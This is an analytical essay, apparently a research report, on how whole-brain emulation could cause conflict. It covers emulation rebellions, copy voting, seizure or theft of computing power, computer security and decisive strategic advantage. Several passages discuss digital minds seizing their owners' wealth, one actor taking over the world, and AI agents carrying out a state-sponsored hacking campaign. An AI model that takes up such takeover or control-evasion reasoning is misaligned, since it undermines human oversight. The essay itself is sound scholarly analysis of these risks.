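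Surveys could also miss a real danger, because an insurgency needs only a few hundred fighters, whose views would barely change average opinion. A handful of people could burn down a scanning laboratory even in a country where almost everyone approved of emulation. That would be sabotage or terrorism, and would fall well short of civil war unless many others joined in.

### Emulations held as property

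*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) is a list of tentative claims about how humans and conscious software might live together. Bostrom and Shulman warn that digital minds could become "an abused subordinate caste". They doubt that asking for consent would be enough to prevent this, since employers could fill an underclass with copies of one unusually compliant person.

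Such emulations would be more completely excluded than almost any group in the data. Many would also feel a sharp loss of status, because each would remember being human. A copy might wake up as a company's equipment, remembering that it had voted and owned a house the week before. People enslaved as adults are perhaps the nearest historical parallel. An employer could reduce resentment by scanning only people who knew the terms and didn't mind them, although their emulations might feel differently once they were living under those terms.

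Copies of the same person would share a past and would probably understand one another easily. Copies of different people might have little in common, and some might feel closer to their human relatives than to other emulations.

Emulations would have the most difficulty organising, since their owner would control the computer they ran on. Bostrom and Shulman point out that they could be mistreated there in many ways without anyone outside noticing. To rebel, emulations would need some way to affect the world outside their computer, such as robots, weapons or human allies. Emulated soldiers and power-grid engineers might have one, while emulated bookkeepers probably would not. The risk of rebellion therefore depends heavily on which jobs people give them.

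Emulations that run faster than humans could rebel more often. Bostrom and Shulman observe that if wars and revolutions happened at their usual intervals on digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. If an excluded group of emulations ran at a thousand times human speed and rebelled at the historical rate of 0.66 per cent per experienced year, it would start six or seven rebellions every calendar year. Nobody knows whether the rate would follow experienced time, and the physical parts of a rebellion would still take as long as they do now.

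Giving emulations legal rights might remove much of their motive for violence. Two arguments about artificial intelligence support this by analogy. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (AXRP, 2025), Salib argues that AI systems would be less likely to attack humanity if they could make contracts, hold property and sue. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), Assadi argues that AIs that owned property would come to rely on the property system and would have reason not to undermine it by robbing or killing humans. The analogy is weakest for emulations on subsistence wages, which might have the right to own property but own nothing, and so have little reason to protect the system.

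### Whether displaced emulations would go quietly

Shulman raised this problem in *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, a 2008 blog post collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He started from Hanson's forecast that free emulations would rent their computers and lose them if they couldn't pay.

Retraining every copy of an emulated worker would be wasteful, because an investor could retrain one and copy it. The untrained copies would lose their jobs and soon the hardware they run on. Shulman imagines millions of copies of a programmer called Alice on one of Google's server farms, all expert in the same programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of another programmer, Bob, offer to do the work for less. The Alices know they will soon face what Shulman calls "the genocide of a tightly knit group of millions". He asks whether they would comply or use politics and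 violence to stay alive. They could look for allies among the many other emulations that expected the same fate.

Shulman thinks the outcome would depend more on numbers, ability and access to weapons than on who legally owned the machines. He concludes that emulations would probably seize their owners' wealth unless the owners had a reliable way to make them obey, even when obeying meant dying. But owners with that much control could also use their emulations to take over the world. His argument implies that the future Hanson describes, in which humans live peacefully on their investments, would be unstable with or without such control.

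Hanson had earlier written that firms would choose people to scan for their sanity and earning power, and that such people were unlikely to be pathologically loyal. In *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap*, his reply to Shulman in the same collection, he argued that they wouldn't need to be, because people with ordinary personalities have lived in societies that accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of the unproductive, and most of those societies were not totalitarian. He also expected lenders to anticipate the danger. They could spread copies out, replace them gradually, train members of one family of copies for different jobs, or promise them a cheap retirement at slow speed. Hanson did not know which method would work best but expected that something would.

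His historical point is weaker than it looks. Past societies also had slave revolts and peasant wars, and it is hard to tell people who accepted their fate from those who never had a chance to resist. The practical measures are more convincing because they target conditions that would otherwise help the Alices act together: they have a strong common identity, they are about to lose everything at the same moment, and they are all in one place. Spreading them out and replacing them gradually would make joint action harder.

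Letting emulations retire by running them slowly would be the cheapest way to keep the peace. If a computer that runs one copy of Alice at full speed costs $10 an hour, and cost falls in proportion to speed, running her at a thousandth of that speed would cost about one cent an hour, plus storage. A million Alices could retire for $10,000 an hour instead of $10 million, so there is probably a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. But the Alices might not be able to trust it. Once slowed down, they would be nearly helpless, and the owner could save the remaining $10,000 an hour by deleting them. They would therefore have good reason to act before they were slowed down, as in a preventive war. A retirement fund held by an independent court or trustee would help, if the owner couldn't overrule it.

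All of this assumes that the Alices object to deletion. Shulman later argued that competition would favour emulations that accept it.

### Votes for copies

Elections depend on neither side being able to manufacture voters, which makes it hard to remedy the exclusion of emulations by giving them the vote. Suppose a town has 1,000 voters, of whom 600 oppose a new tax and 400 support it. If every copy could vote, the supporters could win by making 201 copies of one emulation who reliably supports the tax. If each copy ran on a computer that cost $10 an hour, running them all for an hour on polling day would cost $2,010. The opponents could make copies too, so the result would depend on who copied faster, even if nobody changed their mind. If the supporters doubled their numbers every day and the opponents every two days, the supporters would lead by 1,600 to 1,200 after two days.

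If the town withheld the vote from 9,000 emulations who lived and worked there alongside its 1,000 human voters, nine-tenths of its population would have no say in how it was run. The town could compromise by giving the copies of each original person one vote to share. But if the 9,000 emulations came from ten people, they would have ten votes out of 1,010, or about 1 per cent. The copies would also grow apart as they lived different lives, until sharing a vote made little more sense for them than it would for siblings.

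An emulated population could outgrow a fixed share of political power in weeks, and similar mismatches have contributed to conflict before. Cederman and colleagues found that a group inside a governing coalition was more likely to rebel when it was larger than a more powerful partner, although the statistical evidence is thin because the data contain only 27 rebellions by groups in government. In Lebanon, the presidency was guaranteed to Maronite Christians while the Shiite share of the population grew over several decades. Shiite leaders increasingly resented this arrangement, which helped to draw them into the civil war that began in 1975.

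Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds. The society could, for example, require a permit for each new voter or make copies wait several years before voting. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if they had the same moral status as everyone else, because this would remove much of the incentive to make them. To enforce any of these rules, a government would have to know what was running on every computer that could host a mind, including privately owned ones.

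While humans were in the majority, they could offer emulations the vote in return for a guarantee that humans would keep their property. Once emulations outnumbered humans, they could repeal that guarantee. Humans who foresaw this might refuse to share power, and emulations that expected to be permanently excluded from power would have more reason to revolt.

Bostrom and Shulman propose one way to make such guarantees last. The two sides could hand enforcement to digital minds committed to a particular agreement, such as the protection of a minority's rights, and copy those minds exactly so that the commitment did not change. Both sides would need to be able to inspect the design. If humans could not detect a flaw that emulated engineers had hidden in it, they would have no more reason to trust the enforcer than to trust the original promise.

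## Computing power as a resource worth seizing

A country that ran much of its economy on emulations would keep much of its workforce in data centres. An attacker who captured the data centres intact, or took control of their computers over a network, could gain workers and soldiers as well as property. Governments and rebels have fought over land, slaves and oil for similar reasons. Research on natural resources suggests that the risk of such attacks would depend on whether attackers could loot computing power, how concentrated it was, and whether seizing it would destroy its value.

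A thief might take computing power remotely, unlike land or oil. Much of the danger therefore depends on computer security, as Eckersley and Sandberg argue.

### Hardware as workforce and living space

An emulation would need a computer both to live and to work. Peter Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015) that an emulation could turn a thousandfold increase in resources into a thousandfold increase in capacity by copying itself. A billionaire today also has to be a good leader to turn money into a successful organisation, but copies that shared a goal would need much less managing.

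If emulated workers could be copied, a captured data centre would be more useful than a captured city. Occupiers of a city have to police its inhabitants and get them to work, and many flee or resist. An army that captured a data centre could replace the emulations living there with copies of its own most loyal workers. Those emulations would be in a worse position than the people of an occupied city, whom conquerors usually have some reason to keep alive because they do the work. The emulations would be using computing power that the conquerors wanted for their own copies.

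Whoever seized the hardware would also get most of the profit from the emulations' work. If, as in Hanson's argument, competition pushes an emulated lawyer's wage down to the $10 an hour it costs to rent a computer, almost everything the lawyer earns goes to the computer's owner. A thief who seized 10,000 such machines would collect about $100,000 an hour.

The number of emulated workers that a seized data centre could run would depend on how much computing power each one needed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that each emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of chip that Nvidia makes for AI, at a cost of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips could run ten emulations at most. At that cost, whoever seized the data centre would do better to use the chips for something else.

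Much cheaper emulations are possible in principle. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 scenarios for the technology's arrival and calculated how many emulations a million dollars of computing could run in each. Where slow progress in hardware had been the last obstacle, the number was between a thousandth and one. In the other scenarios it was typically below a thousand, but in about a quarter of them it reached several billion or more. Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take the extreme cases, and he describes many of the model's inputs as his own guesses. A billion-dollar data centre could run between one and a thousand emulations in the first group of scenarios, and a million if each million dollars of computing ran a thousand. Computers would be worth seizing for emulated labour only at the cheaper end of this range.

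### Comparison with oil and minerals

Fearon and Laitin's finding about oil exporters suggests that different resources affect war differently. The political scientist Michael Ross reviewed the research in *What Do We Know About Natural Resources and Civil War?* (2004) and concluded that oil makes civil war more likely, especially separatist war, while gemstones and drugs tend to prolong wars rather than start them. Päivi Lujala's *The Spoils of Nature* (2010) found that oil production raised the risk only when it was on land. Rebels can threaten a pipeline much more easily than an offshore platform.

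Computing power would differ from these resources, and a captured data centre would differ from processor time that someone steals remotely:

| Resource | Can attackers loot it? | Is it concentrated? | Does seizure destroy its value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| River diamonds | Yes, with hand tools | No | Hardly at all |
| Oil on land | Yes, by holding wells or tapping pipelines | Yes | Partly, if wells burn |
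| A captured data centre | Only with power, cooling and skilled staff | Yes | Often, if the owner can disable it |
| Processor time stolen over a network | Yes, if security fails | It hardly matters | No, because the owner keeps the machines running |

Rebels would find a captured data centre much harder to use than a diamond field, because they would need technicians, cooling, spare parts and a great deal of electricity. In most of Sandberg's scenarios, the first emulations use far more energy than a human brain, and in some a single emulation needs more electricity than the whole world produced when he wrote. The owners might not need to retake the building, since they could cut its power. The electricity supply can also be fragile. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), Eckersley gives the example of a Californian substation that took 27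 days to repair after a sniper attacked it in 2013.

A thief who took over computers remotely would not have to pay for the electricity or repair the machines, because the owner would go on doing both. The closest equivalent in the oil industry is tapping a pipeline while the company keeps pumping. Criminals already do something similar when they hijack other people's computers to send spam or mine cryptocurrency. With emulation, a group could also use hijacked computers to run emulated recruits. A rebel group would normally need money and a few hundred willing fighters before it could do much. Control of enough computers might give it the money and at least the planners and technicians.

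Concentrating computing power in a few places would make it a more tempting target for capture by a regular army. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* notes that Hanson's *The Age of Em* has emulations living in perhaps a few megacities, which a few large bombs could destroy. A country could also capture most of its neighbour's workforce by occupying a few places, if it could do so without wrecking them. Within a country, a region with most of the data centres might want to keep their income for itself. Oil-producing regions are in a similar position, and Ross found a particular risk of separatist war there.

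Countries can manufacture computers, unlike oil, so a government that wanted more emulated workers would have to compare the price of buying or building machines with the price of a war. Captured machines would also lose value quickly, whereas an oilfield can produce for decades. If the price of computing halves every two years, a data centre worth $1 billion when it is captured will be worth about $60 million eight years later, even if nothing breaks. War would be more tempting if the attacker needed the machines immediately, or if a rival controlled the factories that made them. These factories are scarcer than data centres and take years to build, so they are more like oilfields, although an occupier would still need their engineers and suppliers.

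### Whether the spoils would survive

Conquest can be profitable even when the target is a complex industrial economy. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman examined cases including the German occupation of western Europe in the Second World War and found that conquerors could extract a great deal from modern societies. Emily Meierding is more pessimistic about oil. In *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), she argues that states very rarely fight major wars to seize it, because local people resist, other countries retaliate, foreign companies refuse to invest and invasion damages the wells. Iraqi troops, for example, set fire to more than 600 wells as they left Kuwait in 1991.

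Owners of computers could probably destroy the machines' value more selectively. *Computing Under Occupation*, a computer security paper, considers how defenders could keep working after a hostile force has taken control of ordinary personal computers, and how they could make the machines worthless to the attacker without badly damaging their own resources. Owners of emulations could encrypt them, so that an invader who unplugged a machine would get the hardware but not the mind. This would protect the emulations from forced labour, but it would do little to protect the hardware if the invader had brought its own emulations to run on it.

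To protect the hardware, owners would need a way to switch it off permanently. In a May 2015 conversation with Open Philanthropy, Eckersley discusses a similar idea for armed drones, which could shut down when they received a secret code. The system could require several people's keys together, but someone could steal the keys or block the code by wrapping part of the drone in aluminium foil. A data centre would do better with chips that stopped working unless the owner reauthorised them every few hours, since blocking the signal would then disable the machines. An invader would have to get around the chips' design or persuade someone to hand over the keys.

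If owners could do this reliably, invading a country for its computers would make little sense. If the invader could break the locks, the same skills would probably let it take control of the computers remotely, and then it might not need to invade.

### Property rights in processor time

Eckersley and Sandberg's central argument is that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processor time, and destabilising if thieves can easily take it. On this view, the risk depends on the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. They also think the order in which researchers solve the remaining problems matters.

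Where property rights hold, a country that wants a larger emulated workforce has to build, buy or rent computers. Its rivals may dislike the result, but they can see much of what it is doing and make deals about it. Taking computers by force requires sending an army, which is expensive and hard to hide.

Easy theft would undermine these deals. Two countries might agree to have a million machines each, but neither could rely on the agreement if the other could take over half of its machines the next night. This is a commitment problem, and giving one side more machines wouldn't solve it. Theft would also make it harder for each side to judge the other's strength, since some of a country's emulated officers might be running on computers in other countries without the owners' knowledge.

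Theft also changes the balance of power more than destruction does. If one of these countries destroyed 100,000 of the other's machines, it would have 1 million against 900,000, a lead of about 11 per cent. If it stole them instead, it would have 1.1 million against 900,000, a lead of about 22 per cent.

Property rights can work without preventing every theft. Banks survive robberies because robberies are rare and the police catch many of the robbers. To protect processor time in the same way, owners would have to notice a theft and work out who was responsible. The Observer Research Foundation (2026), an Indian think tank, warns that identical minds running on many computers would make it harder to establish who did something, which could increase the risk of escalation. If investigators found a copy of a Chinese engineer on a hijacked American server, China might be responsible, but a third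 country could also have stolen the copy.

### If the attacker always wins

Eckersley and Sandberg's *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* includes a scenario called "The Attacker Always Wins", the worst case for property rights, in which a determined attacker can break into any computer however carefully its owner protects it.

If computing power could be seized by hacking, wealth would be a poor guide to strength. A small group with good hackers could take machines from a rich country and use them to run copies of its own members. Another group could then take the machines from it just as easily. Owners would have little reason to invest in computers they expected to lose, and every state would have some reason to attack possible thieves first.

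States could still protect their most important computers by disconnecting them from the network, as Eckersley recommends for backups of critical systems. But emulations on a disconnected computer couldn't easily sell their work abroad, and foreign inspectors would know less about what they were doing. A state could also threaten to bomb the data centres of anyone who stole from it. The threat might prevent a lot of theft, at least by governments with something to lose. But it would also make a computer crime a reason for ordinary war, and a state that misidentified the thief might attack the wrong country. Stateless groups running on other people's machines would be especially hard to deter, because retaliation would hit the owners of those machines, who are victims themselves.

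An emulated administrator would have ordinary human weaknesses, so attackers could try to deceive it. Many attackers already get past good software by deceiving the people who look after it, a method known as social engineering. In his August 2015 conversation with Open Philanthropy, Eckersley warned that complex AI systems used for security might be open to similar tricks. A thief with a stolen copy of an emulated administrator could also practise on it by telling it a lie, seeing whether it worked, then restoring the copy to its saved state and trying another. Security researchers test ordinary programs in a similar way with fuzzers, tools that generate huge numbers of inputs to find the ones that cause trouble.

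If copies of this administrator guarded thousands of data centres, a lie that fooled one would probably fool the rest. Eckersley considers it an open question whether uniform security is worse overall. A single well-funded system can be very hard to break into, but one successful attack compromises everything. Employers could reduce the risk by using copies of several different people as guards and requiring two of them to agree.

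### Why defence might hold

Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively lean towards the view that owners could keep these computers secure. Eckersley knew how insecure computers were, but his 2015 conversations help explain why he still thought this possible. He told Open Philanthropy in May that year that engineers could build computers with encryption at every level, and that nobody did so because such machines would be less convenient.

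In August he told Open Philanthropy that he thought secure hardware would have to be rebuilt from the ground up. Ordinary computers leak information through their timing, power use and radio emissions, because designers have put efficiency ahead of security. They also contain smaller computers with designs from the 1980s and 1990s that nobody has rigorously re-engineered to withstand modern attacks.

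All of these weaknesses come from choices about cost and convenience, so owners might choose differently if they had more to lose. An emulation whose survival depended on its computer would presumably accept a slower but better protected one. Email offers a small precedent. The share of mail providers that encrypted messages between servers rose from about a third to about two thirds after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance and the Electronic Frontier Foundation published scorecards comparing providers. But encrypting email is much easier than redesigning the world's hardware, and Eckersley knew of no credible plan to secure even the chips that connect mobile phones to their networks.

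Mathematical proof may offer stronger protection. Computer scientists have proved that seL4, the small core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Such a proof rules out whole classes of mistakes, but it holds only if the hardware behaves as assumed, and it can't stop an administrator from giving away a password.

A large emulated workforce would help both attackers and defenders, and the effect might depend on how often repairs introduce new flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that an attacker could use. If one in five repairs introduces a new flaw, the defenders will have removed every flaw after about 125 repairs, and they will finish sooner with more programmers. If every repair introduces a new flaw, the total will stay at 100 however many programmers they copy.

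### Current evidence on computer security

AI systems now provide a partial test of what happens when skilled hacking requires much less human labour. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group probably sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that AI agents had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about 30 targets.

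The UK AI Security Institute has estimated that the hacking abilities of AI systems double about every eight months. At that rate they would grow eightfold in two years, and a network's defences could go out of date long before its owner replaced the computers. The estimate comes from test tasks, which may not reflect real attacks well, and the trend may not continue. But as AI reduces the labour an attack requires, ordinary criminals could gain skills that only the best intelligence agencies used to have. Careful use of today's software may therefore not keep a network safe.

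Encryption may not last either. A large enough quantum computer could break some of the methods that have long protected the internet, and in 2024 the American standards agency NIST published replacements designed to resist such attacks. A thief could copy an encrypted emulation and keep the file until someone could break the encryption, so an owner who wanted to protect it for decades would have to worry about future advances.

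Defenders can use the same tools. A company can use AI to find and repair flaws in its own software, and to run practice attacks to learn which of its defences fail. Owners can also move to the newer encryption standards before they store anything as valuable as a mind. AI that is good at mathematics should make proofs about software easier to produce.

Defenders have to install their repairs, however, and organisations such as small utilities and hospitals have long struggled to adopt even existing protections. Well-funded data centres might become very secure while millions of other computers stayed easy to steal. How much this mattered would depend on how much computing power an emulation needed. If each one needed 10,000 advanced chips, thieves could get little use out of poorly protected office computers, and securing a few hundred large sites might be enough. If an office computer could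 run one, a thief could run a large population of emulations on stolen computers without attacking a well-guarded data centre.

On this evidence, processor time on ordinary networks is probably too easy to steal for Eckersley and Sandberg's more hopeful case to hold. The evidence is much less relevant to computers designed for security from the start, which Eckersley thought necessary and which emulations would have the most reason to demand.

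### Whether to publish the technology

Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the safety of open research also depends on computer security. Openness would make the technology safer if owners can secure the computers that run emulations, but it may make the technology more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They lean towards the first view, so they tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free, open-source software.

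On this argument, the effect of publishing the code depends on computer security, which determines whose computers people could run it on. With good security, a small country that downloaded the code could run as many emulations as its own computers could support. More countries would share in the gains, and it would be harder for one government or company to dominate the rest. Eckersley made a similar point about AI to Open Philanthropy, saying that private development risks concentrating power in a small group, but he added that the benefits of openness had to be weighed against its downsides. With bad security, a criminal gang could download the same code and hijack other people's computers to run more emulations than its own could support.

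Secrecy might not work either if computers are insecure. A laboratory that couldn't protect its processor time probably couldn't protect its code, so the most skilled thieves would get the technology while everyone else went without it. This weakens the case for secrecy but doesn't remove it, since a few skilled thieves may be less dangerous than thousands of unskilled ones.

Because a laboratory can't take back what it has published, it has a reason to release the technology in stages as long as nobody knows whether owners can secure their computers. Researchers could start by publishing methods for securing the computers and hold back the code that runs a human mind until they knew how well those methods worked. They would have to decide separately whether to publish brain scans. The code is of little use for labour without a scan to run on it, and publishing a scan would give any thief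 a copy of the same person.

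## Cumulative advantage and power transitions

A country with secure computers could still fall behind one that started running emulations earlier. That head start might become a cumulative advantage, meaning a lead that helps its holder extend it. It could also cause a power transition, in which a rising state approaches or overtakes a dominant one. The argument that this would lead to war assumes that the head start would create a large difference in power and that this difference would make a peaceful settlement harder to reach.

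### What a head start is worth

Suppose two countries have equally large economies, and each begins to grow at the same new rate on the day it starts running emulations. If an economy doubles in time *T* and one country starts earlier by a time *L*, then by the time the second country starts, the first is larger by a factor of

2^(*L*/*T*)

At 3 per cent annual growth, a six-month lead makes a country's economy about 1.5 per cent larger than its rival's, a difference that would hardly matter in a war. If economies double every month, the same lead amounts to six doublings and makes the leader's economy 64 times larger.

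| Growth once emulations are running | Size ratio after a six-month lead | Size ratio after a one-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent a year | 1.015 | 1.03 |
| Doubling every 18 months, as in Hanson's growth model | 1.26 | 1.59 |
| Doubling every month | 64 | 4,096 |
| Doubling every two weeks | 8,192 | 67 million |

How much a head start matters therefore depends mostly on the growth rate. Shortages of energy, metals or factories would presumably end growth at the rates in the last two rows long before one country was 67 million times larger than another.

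As long as both countries keep growing at the same rate, the ratio stays fixed, so the leader keeps its relative advantage but doesn't add to it. After a further time *t*, the leader's size is 2^((*t*+*L*)/*T*) and the follower's is 2^(*t*/*T*), so their ratio is still 2^(*L*/*T*). For example, a month after the sizes were 64 and 1, they are 128 and 2.

The leader's advantage can also disappear. If each country runs out of energy once it has grown to 4,096 times its original size, the leader will stop growing after a year and the follower will catch up six months later. During those six months, the leader would know that its superiority was about to end.

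### Whether the gap would widen

The ratio grows if growth speeds up as a country gets larger. Suppose a country's first doubling takes eight months, the second four, the third two and the fourth one, and a second country follows the same curve four months behind. When the leader completes its first doubling, it is 1.5 times as large as the follower. It is twice as large after the second doubling, three times as large after the third, and five times as large after the fourth, although the follower is still four months behind. This can't go on for long either, because the doubling time would shrink to zero by the sixteenth month.

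Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008) gives a reason to expect something like this in research on emulation itself. Once an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human engineer earns, the project that made it can use copies to improve the software. Shulman calls the project's stock of knowledge *s*, its hardware *h*, and the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run *e*. Knowledge then grows at the rate

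d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*

where *e* itself depends on *s*, because better knowledge makes the software more efficient. If *e* rises in exact proportion to *s*, knowledge doubles at regular intervals. If *e* rises more slowly than that, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if it rises faster, growth accelerates.

Hardware matters in all three cases. In the proportional case, ten times the hardware cuts the doubling time to a tenth, for example from ten months to one. If two countries had the same scientific knowledge but different numbers of computers, the gap between them would then widen. Shulman expects governments to notice this, take over any firm that had a cheap method of emulation, and give the project a large share of the nation's server farms.

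Hanson replied that having a profitable product doesn't make a firm better at finding the next one. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $10 an hour to run and rents for $50. A firm that keeps the engineer for its own research gives up $50 an hour in rent, the same price a competitor would pay to hire the engineer. The firm is richer than its competitors but has no special advantage in research, and competitors with good prospects can borrow to fund their own.

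This works if the leader rents out its emulations. Shulman thought it would have good reason not to, because selling emulations risks leaking the method for making them, and being the only one with that method is worth more than early sales. A government that wanted military superiority would care even less about lost rent. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether the leader would see itself as a business or as a combatant.

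Software is also only one part of an economy. Faster research doesn't make concrete set faster or power stations quicker to build, at least until it produces better construction methods. Shulman's argument makes it plausible that progress in software would accelerate, but the conclusion that production of tanks, ships and computers would also accelerate needs further assumptions.

### Pressure to drop the rules

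Countries could respond to emulation with bans, limits on copying or protection for workers. Shulman argues that such rules might not survive international competition. If economies could double in weeks, a country that allowed self-sacrificing emulations could quickly gain economic and military superiority over countries that lacked or banned them. Other countries might abandon their rules to avoid falling behind. If they didn't, the less regulated country could spread its values as its power grew, possibly by force.

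When economies grow very fast, even mild regulation can quickly leave a country far behind its rivals. Suppose two economies start at the same size. One doubles every four weeks, and the other has safety rules that stretch its doubling time to five. After a year the first has doubled 13 times and the second 10.4 times, so the first is about six times larger. The same proportional slowdown today would cut annual growth from 3 per cent to 2.4 per cent and leave the regulated country about 0.6 per cent smaller after a year. Governments routinely accept losses of that size, but they seem much less likely to accept a sixfold loss of relative power in a year to guarantee each copy a minimum wage.

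A state could also fall behind while it deliberates. If a rival's economy doubled every month, it would grow eightfold during a three-month parliamentary debate over whether to legalise emulation. If Hanson is right that the first places to welcome emulations would soon dominate the world, even cautious legislators would have a strong reason to hurry.

A country that banned emulations could still buy shares in the economy of one that didn't, and its citizens might become rich from the dividends. But the shares would not give it an army, and the stronger country could confiscate them. To avoid falling behind militarily, several countries could adopt the same limits at once. They would then have to check on each other, as Shulman's joint inspection teams are meant to do.

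### How quickly others would catch up

In the same 2008 debate, Hanson argued that the leading project could hardly be much more than a year ahead. There are probably few fundamentally different ways to emulate a brain, so competitors wouldn't have to start over once one of them worked. News of a success would attract enormous investment, and information would leak. The first team to run an emulation might not be the first to sell one, and a third team might be the first to make them cheap. Hanson thought a leading nation might come to dominate the world about as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, which was far short of conquering it.

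An economy that doubles every month grows by a factor of about 4,000 in a year, so Hanson's estimate of a year's lead is reassuring only if growth takes a while to reach that speed. He expected it to, because regulators would have to approve emulations, firms would have to learn to use them, and customers would have to accept them. On that view, rivals would have their own emulations running before the fastest growth began.

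Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made a related argument about artificial intelligence in a contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of the online study guide to Bostrom's book. New technologies usually spread because their inventors earn more by selling them widely, and a small group that keeps an invention to itself will still do research more slowly than everyone else combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. This is a strong argument against a takeover by a small firm, but a much weaker one against a takeover by a great power, because a state with a fifth of the world's output could match the rest combined by raising its productivity fourfold.

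Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, questions whether the leader has to outpace the rest of the world. In his simple model, every AI project can use its own secrets and whatever others have published. The project with the most secrets therefore has access to the most knowledge, even if the others together produce far more. He estimates that a project might stay three years ahead, and that if progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, this would be equivalent to a lead of 30 to 300 years in that period. He thinks a 30-year lead then would have been enough to conquer the world.

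His estimate assumes that progress speeds up while the rate of leaks stays mostly the same. He argues that people and their institutions would still be keeping the secrets. Britain failed to stop its early industrial technology from going abroad, but it had to keep a whole economy's secrets for decades, whereas an AI project would have to keep only its own for a few years. The assumption is less convincing for emulation, because emulated spies could also think faster, and a thief who copied the right files would have the emulations as well as the instructions for making them.

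The history of nuclear weapons suggests that leaks shorten a lead without removing it. Shulman and Armstrong, writing about artificial intelligence in 2011, point out that the first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, and Britain had officially taken part in it, but their first tests still came four and seven years after the American one.

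### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. That actor could use its lead to form a singleton, his term for a single agency that makes decisions at the highest level worldwide and can solve all major coordination problems. According to Grace's summary, leading technology projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of their nearest followers. Bostrom worries that if progress accelerates, even a project that started just behind might still be far inferior when the first one finishes.

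It is hard to say how large an economic lead would have to be to be decisive. The American economy is hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, far more than the factor of 64 in the earlier example, yet the United States still can't safely disarm North Korea. Nuclear weapons let a very poor country do unacceptable damage to a very rich one. An emulating country would have a decisive advantage over nuclear powers only if it could destroy, disable or intercept nearly all of their weapons.

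Shulman and Armstrong argue that a rival a few months behind could be many generations behind in technology. A new generation of weapons seldom makes the previous one useless, but a lead of ten generations might make a rival's weapons useless. They think such a lead could allow a state to disarm nuclear-armed rivals. Nobody can say which inventions would make this possible, and some problems, such as finding a quiet submarine in a large ocean, may stay hard no matter how many engineers work on them.

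Forecasts differ widely on whether advanced AI would give one country a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, puts the chance at more than 50 per cent if that country alone developed an AI far beyond human ability. A reader who had investigated the same question put it below 10 per cent, largely because reliably preventing nuclear retaliation is so difficult. Emulations start from human ability, so the case for a quick decisive advantage is probably weaker for them unless they can run very fast or make much better minds.

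Emulated labour could also far exceed humanity's capacity without giving any one actor power over the others. If hundreds of companies and governments used emulations, none of them would control all of that labour.

### Two theories of how shifts cause war

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed power transition theory in 1958. He saw world politics as a hierarchy, with a dominant state at the top that shapes the rules to suit itself. Countries industrialise at different times and grow at different rates, so other states eventually catch up with the dominant one. Organski thought war was most likely when a rising state that disliked the existing rules became nearly as powerful as the dominant state or overtook it.

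Powell's account of preventive war requires only a rising side whose promises won't hold once it is stronger. It has no hierarchy and doesn't need a dissatisfied challenger. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), he argues that if the shift in power is large and rapid enough, the rising side is certain to want to break its promises.

The theories disagree about when emulation would be dangerous. A country that began at an eighth of its rival's size and doubled monthly would be eight times its rival's size after six months, and it would spend only a few weeks near equality. The dangerous period would therefore be short on Organski's account. On Powell's account, the danger would come from the speed of the change and would be greatest beforehand, while the initially larger country was still ahead.

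Organski and later his colleague Jacek Kugler saw support for power transition theory in the record of great-power wars, but others have disputed this reading. Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, found little support for any of the theory's main empirical implications. They argue that a single state has almost never been able to order the European or international system in its own interests for long, and that power transitions are very rare. The United States also overtook Britain without a war between them, which is a well-known exception to the theory.

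Writers often apply the theory to China and the United States. Kim and Gates (2015), in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*, observe that people now routinely compare China with Germany a century ago. Fearon (2026), in *What explains increasing risk of military conflict*, argues that such accounts "don't work as stated" because the two countries share no border, have no territorial dispute with each other, and can't plausibly invade each other. Since both have nuclear weapons, he doesn't expect this to change much whichever economy becomes larger.

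Fearon suggests a different sequence, in which states arm to bargain more effectively over something other than their own security, such as who governs Taiwan. The arming then creates fears of a coming shift in power, which can make war attractive. He thinks Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine fits this sequence, because Putin saw an opportunity that would disappear as Ukraine acquired more weapons, especially longer-range missiles. On this view, emulation would be most dangerous between states that already had a serious dispute. It could also undo Fearon's reason for optimism about the great powers, if it let one of them disarm another.

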